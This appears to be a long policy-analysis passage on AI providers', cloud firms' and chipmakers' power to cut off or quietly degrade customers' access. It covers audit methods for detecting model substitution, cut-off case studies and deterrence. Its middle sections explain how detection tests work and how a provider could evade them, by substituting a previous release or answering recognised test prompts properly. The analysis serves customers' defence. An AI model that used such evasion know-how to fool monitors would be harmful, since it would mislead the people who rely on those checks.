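A cloud company can suspend an account as fast as a model developer can, and the damage may be wider, because one account often holds a hospital's databases, staff logins and backups. A suspension can also be narrow. In September 2025, Microsoft turned off some storage and AI services for one unit of the Israeli military and continued to serve the rest.

The hospital's data may survive, but the hospital may be unable to use it. Contracts often give a departing customer time to collect its files, but that is little help if the customer can't log in. A second copy of the patient records stored elsewhere may not help either, because the hospital can't read it if the cloud company holds the only decryption keys.

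Limiting capacity is a slower way for a cloud company to apply pressure. The company normally has to supply any computing power the hospitals have reserved by contract, but it can refuse to renew the reservation or say that nothing is available when they want to expand. The hospitals would see the refusal and could ask whether other customers were getting the same answer, but they couldn't inspect the company's spare capacity to find out whether the shortage was real.

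### Chips

Refusing a sale or licence doesn't stop chips that are already installed. Withholding software updates wouldn't stop them either, but after a year or two the owner would lack security fixes and might struggle to run newer AI models efficiently. As a precedent, Huawei's new phones came without Google's apps after the US restricted exports to the company in 2019.

Two proposals would give the maker or its government more control after delivery. One is a location check. Usually, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Cables take detours, so the chip is probably closer. The check can show that a chip isn't where its buyer claimed, but not who is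 renting it.

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require them for advanced chips under export control. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. But at the end of 2025, US law did not require chips to have location checks or a way to be disabled remotely.

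The more drastic proposal is to disable chips remotely. In one design, the chip needs a new digitally signed licence every few months and stops working, or slows down, when the licence expires. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about its H20 chip, Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

If governments required this feature, chipmakers would have much more leverage, because they could withhold chips almost as fast as a provider can withhold a model. Buyers would know this in advance and would have a strong reason to look for other chips.

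### What usage records reveal

A provider can learn a lot about a customer before deciding whether to put pressure on it. This is the panopticon effect at the level of a single account. The most obvious source of information is the text of the customer's requests, and providers do examine usage for some purposes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had traced a hacking campaign through activity on its service and closed the accounts involved.

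Billing records can be nearly as useful. They contain no text, but they show how many requests each account sends and when. If the hospitals' requests fall to zero for three hours one Sunday, the hospitals may have been testing a fallback. If requests fall by 5 per cent every week, they may be moving to a rival. If requests never fall, even during a payment dispute with the provider, they probably have no alternative. The provider could use such records to estimate L, T and s, perhaps better than the minister can.

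The provider could respond with a threat or a discount, and either might keep the ministry quiet. There seems to be no documented case of an AI provider using a customer's records to put political pressure on that customer. But providers can do this, because they need usage figures for billing.

Retention rules limit how long a provider keeps the text of requests, and some business contracts forbid it to store the text at all. These rules can change, as they did in May 2025, when a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not cover business customers whose contracts already prevented it from storing their requests. Even these contracts don't normally stop a provider from counting requests.

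Internal controls can also restrict what employees see. While Anthropic was investigating its faults in 2025, its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, particularly those users had not reported. The company gives this as one reason it took so long to find the cause. That is only the company's own account, but it suggests that rules that keep a provider from studying its customers also make accidents harder to diagnose.

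If the hospital group privately deploys an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer sees neither the text nor the number of its requests. If it rents the machines, the cloud company can still see how much computing power it uses, and possibly more, depending on who controls the encryption. Most leading closed models can't be run on a customer's own machines, because their developers won't hand over the trained parameters.

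### How to test for a change

To help detect a switch to a weaker model, a hospital can save a fixed set of prompts, send them repeatedly, and compare the answers with earlier ones. One bad letter isn't enough evidence, because a model's wording is partly random and even good models make mistakes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring system that makes this kind of comparison, called a *two-sample test*, to check whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

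Suppose the hospital writes a deliberately borderline referral and asks the model to label it "urgent" or "routine". In January it sends the referral 200 times and gets "urgent" 120 times, or 60 per cent. In June it does the same and gets "urgent" 96 times, or 48 per cent.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the hospital pools all 400 answers and splits them at random into two groups of 200, thousands of times. If the model had not changed between January and June, the random groups would often differ as much as the real ones. A gap of at least 12 percentage points appears in only about 2 per cent of the splits, so the model has probably changed.

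If the hospital had 50 answers from each month and the percentages were the same, a gap that large would appear in about 32 per cent of the shuffles. The hospital would learn very little from that result, even though the change could be just as real.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the hospital runs the test every day and raises the alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year. It can reduce that number by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, but then it will miss more of the small changes.

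A positive result also doesn't show that the model got worse. The provider may have improved it, fixed a safety problem or moved it to new hardware. To find out whether it got worse, staff would have to check its answers against known correct ones, which takes more work.

### What the audits found

The test in this example is a simple version of one that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used in *Model Equality Testing* to check 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each service offered one of four Llama models, which are open-weight, so the researchers could run reference copies themselves.

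They sent 20 to 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each. Their test compares pairs of answers and counts the positions where the characters match. If the service's answers match the reference copy's much less often than answers within each set match one another, the service differs from the reference copy. In simulations with deliberately altered models, a version of this test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across the alterations, which included watermarks and *quantization* (storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run).

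Eleven of the 31 services failed. Some of those were further from the reference than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. A mistake in the settings could also cause a failure, so the results don't show that anyone intended to cheat. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

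Gao and colleagues also compared statistical distance with accuracy on coding problems. Services whose answers differed more tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39). A hospital that found a large difference would therefore have reason to investigate, but it would not yet know whether its patients were worse off.

Later work showed that these tests can miss a lot. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell original models' answers from those of quantized versions. The classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Similar classifiers had been right about 98 per cent of the time when the two models were unrelated. Asking the model to identify itself was no better, since its answer might include its family or developer but rarely its correct size or precision.

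Some services also return *log probabilities*, which show how likely each possible next word was according to the model. These carry much more information than the chosen word alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used them to monitor 189 services hourly for more than four months by sending the letter "x". They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked.

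When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. One of those two, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't show whether a change came from a new model or new hardware. It also works only where the provider returns log probabilities, which just 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, did.

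*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from the words it produces. The researchers looked for prompts for which a model's two most likely next words were almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, such a prompt can produce either word, but a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so the prompt then produces only one. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year for each service.

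One of the eight changes had a public explanation. Together AI had announced in its changelog that requests for an older Mistral model would go to a different model. A customer who hadn't read the announcement could have found the change by testing.

Detection becomes harder if a provider substitutes a weaker model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of test requests needed as

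ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

The number of tests needed to catch a provider sending some requests to a weaker model depends on the share of requests sent there, the chance that one of the weaker model's answers gives it away, and the accepted chance of missing it altogether. In one experiment with a small model, the best prompt exposed a heavily quantized version 42 per cent of the time. If a tenth of requests went to that version, about 72 tests would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. A prompt that allowed little variety exposed it only 6 per cent of the time, barely above the 5 per cent false-positive rate.

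Honest providers' answers differ too, because they run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test meant to allow for this. The test uses a reference copy of the model to measure how surprising each answer is, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. Across the 26 honest services checked, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. In 13 of 16 simulated cases where a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time using 200 requests.

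In one exception, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The test almost never detected the substitution when the older model supplied one answer in ten, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when it supplied one in four. A provider that wanted to avoid attention could therefore substitute the previous release. The hospital would often lose less from such a close substitute, though a small drop in accuracy could still matter for urgent referrals.

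### When only the developer has a copy

Most of these audits checked companies that host somebody else's open-weight model. The hospital's main worry is about a closed model. Only the developer has an authentic copy of a closed model, so an outside auditor has nothing independent to compare with the model being served.

Users can still compare the model with its own past, as in the referral example. That can reveal a change, but not a model that was weaker than advertised from the start. Resellers, which pass requests on to other firms' models, are easier to check. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sets out a test that compares a reseller's answers with those of a reference service, including for closed models. The comparison won't show whether the reference service itself is degraded.

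A ministry that fears being singled out may learn most by comparing its answers with another customer's. It could ask a friendly company to send the same prompts to the same model with the same settings, then run a two-sample test on the two sets of answers, which requires no reference copy. A clear difference between the accounts would be much better evidence of selective treatment than a change over time, because an ordinary update should eventually reach both.

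Comparing results from different accounts wouldn't prove whether a provider was deliberately degrading one customer's service. Providers often release updates to some customers before others, and two accounts may reach different data centres. The provider might also recognise test prompts and answer them properly while degrading its other answers. A group of customers that regularly exchanged results could rule out some innocent explanations, but it would have to exist before the dispute began.

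Stronger guarantees need the provider's help. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *IMMACULATE* that customers check a small, random fraction of requests, using cryptographic evidence that the provider ran the promised model. They report that this reduces throughput by less than 1 per cent. A customer could make such checks a condition of its contract, but one that already depends on the provider may lack the bargaining power to do so.

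### How long Anthropic took to find its own faults

On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents, which made the answers worse. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work between servers made the first fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

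Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It began fixing the faults in early September. On 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, reported that the company had found the causes. Anthropic gave a full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault.

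Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults also affected users unevenly, and some had no trouble. About 30 per cent of those who used its coding tool during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. Customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud were largely unaffected, since misrouting there peaked at 0.18 per cent of requests.

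Regular testing by customers might not have helped much in the first weeks. If a hospital had sent 200 test requests when 0.8 per cent were going wrong, it would have received one or two bad answers on average, with a 20 per cent chance of receiving none. At 16 per cent, it would have expected 32 bad answers.

In a second episode, on 4 March 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding tool, from "high" to "medium". The Decoder reports that the company did this to reduce long delays, after internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. Two other changes, including an instruction to give shorter answers, caused further problems until 20 April.

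Once again, Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), all three changes were in the product built around the model and did not affect the model or direct access to it. A customer that tested the model directly would therefore have found nothing wrong while its programmers were getting worse results, so customers need to test the service their staff use.

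In both cases many thousands of people used the affected services, and Anthropic wanted to find the cause. If a provider quietly degraded service only for the health ministry's hospitals, there would be far fewer complaints, and the company investigating them would have caused the problem, so the public might never hear of it.

The provider's employees might notice deliberate interference with a customer's access, because somebody has to change the settings and others may come across the change later. That makes a secret campaign against many customers risky, but a brief campaign against one customer less so. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received versions of the Grok chatbot with altered instructions. Chauvin and colleagues note that two of these incidents were blamed on rogue employees, so a change may not need many people's cooperation.

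## What customers and states have done when access was cut

Open cut-offs usually become public because the target complains or the company explains its decision, whereas a secret slowdown may go unnoticed by the public. Since 2025, several companies and institutions have lost access to AI or office software, or been told they would, for reasons other than unpaid bills. Their responses give some idea of whether targets give in, find a substitute or turn against the supplier.

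### Windsurf and Cursor

In early June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to its models, days after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its announcement, which is preserved in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that ran the same models, but not enough. Free users could use the models only with their own Anthropic API key. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch, and complained publicly that Anthropic's conduct would harm many in the industry.

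Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan linked the decision to cut Windsurf's access to Claude to its possible sale to OpenAI, and also blamed a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). If capacity really was short, Anthropic lost very little by cutting Windsurf off.

OpenAI's talks with Windsurf then collapsed. VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin* reports that Google hired the chief executive and other senior staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and that Cognition, another AI coding start-up, bought the rest of the company. Paying users had Claude again by 16 July, about six weeks after the cut-off. There is no sign that Windsurf abandoned the OpenAI sale, which Anthropic had objected to, to get Claude back.

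Windsurf's experience didn't stop Cursor, a larger coding tool, from selling itself to a rival of its suppliers. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. The deal is some evidence against a lasting deterrent effect from Windsurf's case, though a price that high might have persuaded Cursor to sell even if it feared losing access.

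Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It said Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, but would supply no new models in the meantime.

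Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. If that was also their share of spending, and σ is 2, the formula from trade economics implies that losing them would have raised Cursor's effective price by about 5 per cent. Truell had reason to play down the damage, and the average could hide users who relied entirely on OpenAI.

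Those users had partial fallbacks. They could connect their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this would not cover autocomplete or background agents. They could also switch to Claude, which remained available in Cursor even though a competitor of Anthropic owned the tool. A year earlier, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf over a possible sale to a competitor.

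The cut-off never took place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the newer GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's flagship. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over how its models and their outputs are used.

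It is hard to tell who gave way. The companies did not publish the details of those protections, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that they did not publish the financial terms either. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. If either guess is right, SpaceX could offer OpenAI something it wanted, which few hospitals could do.

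Hiru News' *Google limits Meta's use of its Gemini AI models* carries a Reuters summary of a *Financial Times* story based on unnamed sources. According to the story, Google told Meta around March 2026 that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. Reuters could not verify this. Meta told staff to use AI more sparingly and moved work to its own model, according to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). The reported reason was a shortage that also affected other customers, so even if confirmed, the case would show how a large company adapts to rationing but not how it responds to punishment.

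### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic had never officially sold its models in China, but Chinese companies used them through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever that organisation operated. The main reasons given in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) are that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might use Claude's answers to train competing models. The announcement mentions no notice period.

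Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could affect revenue "in the hundreds of millions", according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Anthropic's total revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so even $200 million would have been more than 4 per cent of it. The company risked this loss without an official letter forcing it to. This is evidence against the view that commercial interest rules out cut-offs, though Anthropic also wanted to slow down competitors.

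Trae, a coding app backed by the Chinese company ByteDance, dropped Claude in November 2025. Reports differ on what replaced it. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) reports that Trae would use models from OpenAI and Google as well as China's DeepSeek, while Digital Watch's *ByteDance cuts use of Claude after Anthropic blocks China access* reports a move to domestic alternatives. KrASIA's account seems more reliable because it names the models and attributes the plan to Trae. If it is correct, Trae was able to replace one American supplier with two others.

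Other companies ignored the ban. In 2026, staff at ByteDance and Ant Financial were still using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, through cloud services, Singapore subsidiaries or software that disguises a user's location, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* claims that employers tolerated this or even reimbursed the cost. Chinese companies had their own coding tools by then, so the continued use suggests that many programmers still preferred Claude.

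Alibaba then banned Claude Code and offered its staff an in-house tool, Qoder, instead. The ban followed reports that Claude Code contained hidden code that could identify users in China. An Anthropic employee described the code as an experiment to counter account abuse. Fear of being watched did more to drive this customer away than nine months of formal exclusion had.

### Three disputes over Microsoft's services

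Three cases involving Microsoft matter more to governments, because the targets were a court, an oil refiner and part of an army. In two of them, the target mainly lost email rather than AI, but the supplier's position was similar.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

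Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said that it never stopped or suspended services to the court. The company acknowledged that it was in contact with the ICC throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of Khan from its services. Both versions could be true, since the court remained a customer while one official lost his account, but Microsoft's wording does not make clear who disconnected him.

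The court did not withdraw the warrant. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, supplied by a company the German government owns. Microsoft told *The New York Times* that it had revised its policies and had not suspended the accounts of four ICC judges whom Washington sanctioned in June.

The second case began on 18 July 2025, when the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later, Nayara lost access to its Microsoft email, Teams messaging and its own data. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted without notice, even though Nayara had paid for its licences and neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft said little in public, except that it was discussing continuity of service with the European Commission.

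Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services about eight days after suspending them, before the court had to rule. The lawsuit probably helped, but Microsoft may also have found that EU sanctions did not require it to cut off an Indian company in India. Microsoft, an American company, had apparently applied European rules to an Indian customer, presumably to protect its large business in Europe.

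In the third case, Microsoft enforced its own terms of service. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli-Palestinian news organisations reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company hired lawyers to investigate. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because it does not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

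Smith said that the investigators found support for parts of the reporting without reading the customer's files. They relied on Microsoft's own business records, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands. An Israeli official said that the decision did not harm the military's capabilities. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud. If that is right, the unit had about seven weeks' warning from the press, and the cut-off did much less damage than it could have done without that warning.

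### The six cases compared

| Case | What the target lost | Stated reason | Notice | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC prosecutor, by May 2025 | Microsoft email | US sanctions | None reported | Swiss email; court plans new software | Warrant stayed in force |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Most direct access to Claude | Reported sale to OpenAI; scarce computing power | Under a week | Public complaint; other suppliers | Access back in about six weeks, under a new owner |
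| Nayara, July 2025 | Email, Teams, its own data | EU sanctions, apparently | None, according to Nayara | Lawsuit; Indian email provider | Access back in about eight days |
| Chinese-owned firms, September 2025 | All Anthropic services | National security | None stated | Substitutes, evasion, Alibaba's own ban | Ban still in force in 2026 |
| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Some cloud storage and AI | Mass surveillance of civilians | Seven weeks of press coverage | Moved its data, reportedly | No public sign of restoration |
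| Cursor, August 2026 | OpenAI's models (threatened only) | Distrust of its new owner | Eleven weeks | Negotiation; other models | Threat withdrawn |

Almost every target found at least a partial substitute, and none clearly gave in. SpaceX came closest when it accepted new restrictions to keep OpenAI's models. Nayara sued its supplier, and the ICC decided to leave its own. These cases seem to support sceptics who doubt that dependence deters resistance, especially since most targets had little or no formal warning.

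But four of the six disputes were about who owned the target or might soon own it. Windsurf couldn't have kept Claude by dropping a lawsuit or softening a regulation, because Anthropic wasn't asking for either. Nayara and the Chinese-owned companies couldn't have kept their services that way either. Only the ICC was resisting a powerful government when it lost a service, and the demand came from the US government rather than Microsoft.

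The ICC case also suggests that people around a target may give in even when the target does not. The Associated Press reported that some non-governmental organisations had stopped working with the court and six senior officials had left over concerns about sanctions. The sanctions threatened Americans with fines and prison for helping Khan, so his email account was probably a small part of their reasoning. Those departures would not be counted in a study that looked only at whether the warrant survived.

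### How governments responded to June 2026

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. The effect on foreign institutions was small, but governments learned that a US order could cut off access. Their responses fall into three groups. *Accommodation* means giving Washington something it wants in the hope of keeping access. *Hedging* means continuing to cooperate with Washington while preparing to depend on it less. Resistance, as before, means acting against the bid for power itself.

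*Politico* called the order a "wake-up call", according to Semafor, and leaders across Europe urged the continent to develop its own frontier models. A prominent figure on the French far right warned that countries without them would always depend on other powers' choices. Such statements are at most the beginning of hedging, because a politician risks almost nothing by making them and they don't oblige anyone to pay for a model or defy an American demand.

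Days later, the G7 leaders met in France and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Their discussion was a form of accommodation, because an ally that joins such a scheme accepts that Washington decides whom to trust. Reiners reports no agreement and writes that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since. But Washington withdrew the June order at the end of that month, so his description fits the broader direction of policy better than the treatment of those two models.

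The European Union's entry into Pax Silica is the clearest example of accommodation. Pax Silica is an American initiative to build an alliance around the AI supply chain, partly to break China's hold on critical minerals. The EU joined in late June, around the time Washington was relaxing its order. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign and mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models. According to Reiners, he did not get even an informal guarantee.

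France dropped its objection to joining in return for informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American controls on chip technology. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The EU signed without securing its supply of American AI, but it remained free to set its own controls on those machines, the one chokepoint it controls.

This could be slight support for the dependence view, since a government that had just seen a cut-off moved closer to the state responsible. But the EU also had its own reasons to join, including worries about Chinese minerals. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether France was already prepared to drop its objection before 12 June.

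By October the EU and Canada were planning a broad partnership to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. So far this is hedging, but it would become resistance if the partners used it to refuse an American demand together. The idea predates the June order. In January Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that great powers were using economic integration as a weapon and that middle powers should act together.

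Jacob Helberg, the US State Department official responsible for economic policy, dismissed Europe's plans for independence as backward and counterproductive. Reiners complains that Helberg ignored the reasons for them.

None of these governments' moves challenged the order itself. The most direct challenge was a lawsuit by a company, Legion LegalTech, which had barely begun when Washington withdrew the controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cyber security and technology companies that had hoped for wider access to the models. For most of them, waiting was cheaper than a legal fight, and the models were back within three weeks.

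### Why successful deterrence leaves no cases to count

Suppose 100 health ministries dislike the provider's planned purchase of its last serious rival, and each faces the same costs and benefits as the ministry in the earlier example. Eighty have no fallback, so joining the lawsuit would have an expected cost of 32 million pounds each and an expected benefit of 20 million, and they stay out. The other 20 sue because they have a second model that can do 60 per cent of the work, which lowers their expected cost to 14 million.

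The provider retaliates by cutting off half of the ministries that sue. A researcher who collects every known cut-off finds ten ministries, all of which sued rather than give in. Each lost 24 million pounds, compared with the 60 million that a ministry without a fallback would have lost. The researcher might conclude that cut-offs are survivable and the threat is weak, although the threat deterred 80 per cent of the provider's potential opponents from suing.

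The sample is misleading because the ministries with the most to lose never entered it. The six real cases have the same problem. Cursor sent only 5 per cent of its traffic to OpenAI, so it could risk losing that access by selling to Musk's SpaceX. A start-up that sent 95 per cent might have turned SpaceX down, and nobody would have written about it.

An absence of cut-offs would be just as hard to interpret. If the provider in this example could never retaliate, all 100 ministries would sue and it would cut off none of them. It would also cut off none if its threat scared them all out of suing.

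Researchers who study economic sanctions have dealt with this problem for decades. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Drezner examined American attempts at coercion, including the many that ended at the threat stage. Those produced larger concessions than the attempts in which Washington imposed sanctions, so studies that counted only imposed sanctions had underestimated how effective coercion was.

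Targets and journalists publicise dramatic cut-offs, while a company that loses a model and switches to another the same day has little to announce. A list compiled from the news may therefore leave out the easiest recoveries as well as the most frightened customers, and these omissions would skew it in opposite directions.

### What happened to laws after a threat

A better sample would start with companies' public warnings that a proposed law could make them withdraw a service. Researchers can then check what the legislature did next, whether or not the company carried out the threat. A few such cases exist, mostly from before governments depended on AI.

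In January 2021 Google said it would have to withdraw its search engine from Australia if a proposed law made it pay news publishers on the government's terms. Google handled more than 90 per cent of Australian searches. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that his government didn't respond to threats, and Microsoft offered its Bing search engine as a replacement. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers.

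Facebook went further and in February blocked news in Australia for about a week. The block also removed pages belonging to health services and charities. Facebook called their removal a mistake, though whistleblowers later alleged that it was a deliberate negotiating tactic. Parliament passed the law, but only after the government added amendments that Facebook wanted, including a period of mediation before compulsory arbitration. By then both companies had made voluntary deals, and the government did not apply the law's toughest provisions to either of them.

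Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Facebook's owner, Meta, removed news from its services in August and was still blocking it at the end of 2025. Canada kept the law. Many Canadians lost a convenient source of news, but they had a good substitute because they could still visit publishers' websites.

OpenAI tried something similar in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the law in 2024 with obligations for general-purpose models. OpenAI had also lobbied for changes to the text, so its influence on the law may have come from persuasion rather than from Altman's statement. Few European institutions could have relied on ChatGPT for essential work six months after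 its launch, so even a firm threat would have put little pressure on the EU.

Canada made the most complete retreat, after a threat from the US government. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which applied mainly to large American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. The United States had threatened Canada's exports, not its access to technology. This fits the argument that a government that can impose tariffs has little need for a kill switch, but it isn't evidence of how a country would respond to the fear of losing AI.

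Public threats are a biased sample too, because a company usually makes one only after private lobbying has failed. A comparison around June 2026 might avoid some of this bias, because the order raised the perceived risk of a cut-off for every foreign government at once, whatever each had been doing. If dependence deters resistance, then over the following year governments with poor alternatives should delay, weaken or drop more bills to regulate American AI companies than governments that can easily switch providers.

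## What losing access costs and how long replacement takes

Customers who keep quiet for fear of a cut-off may be right about the danger, or they may exaggerate it, as Germany's leaders apparently did with Russian gas. Whether they are right depends mostly on two quantities in the deterrence condition, the monthly loss (L) and the replacement time (T). There seems to be no published measurement of either for an organisation that lost a model after relying on it for years, but we can get some idea of L from outages, bans and experiments, and we can estimate T step by step.

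### Work that waits, falls back or stops

Some of the hospital group's AI work can wait. The drugs committee can read its summaries of research papers next month instead of this week. A weaker model can do other work, such as writing discharge letters. Staff would have to check the letters more carefully, but patients would still get them.

Work that stops is the expensive part of L. Suppose an AI *agent*, software in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, reads each referral overnight, looks up the patient's history and books an appointment. If the original model gets 99.5 per cent of steps right, it completes a ten-step booking correctly about 95 per cent of the time. A weaker model that gets 95 per cent of steps right does so about 60 per cent of the time. The hospital might have to turn the agent off, and it no longer employs the clerks who used to make the bookings.

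An organisation that loses AI can also lose less output than the amount of work AI does would suggest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers and estimated that successive AI coding tools raised the number of changes they saved by 180 per cent in total, but raised finished releases by only 30 per cent, because people still had to do other steps. If removing the tools reversed those gains, saved changes would fall by 64 per cent and releases by 23 per cent. Both would fall further for a team that had dismissed half its programmers in the meantime.

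Security companies that monitor customers' networks report that AI has cut their investigations from hours to minutes, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A team with only enough people for the shorter investigations would quickly fall behind if it lost access to AI.

### Why outages are a poor guide

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud data centres in Virginia disrupted websites and apps worldwide for about 15 hours. On 18 November, a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people for several hours. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* reports that another ChatGPT outage lasted 34 hours. It warns that when their usual tool fails, employees look for replacements themselves, which makes them easy targets for anyone offering fake tools.

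The loss per day from a cut-off probably rises at first and then falls, so the loss from a long cut-off can't be estimated by scaling up the loss from a short outage. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about nine hours a year, and a six-month cut-off lasts about 500 times as long. Staff can clear a nine-hour backlog with some overtime, but they can't do that after six months. Most customers would find some kind of substitute within six months, though, whereas nobody rewrites software for an outage that should end by the evening.

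Woodward and Rogoyski report that the June 2026 withdrawal forced some businesses to stop work mid-task, and that continuity plans did not cover a withdrawal the provider could not reverse. But the models were too new for the episode to show much about long-term dependence.

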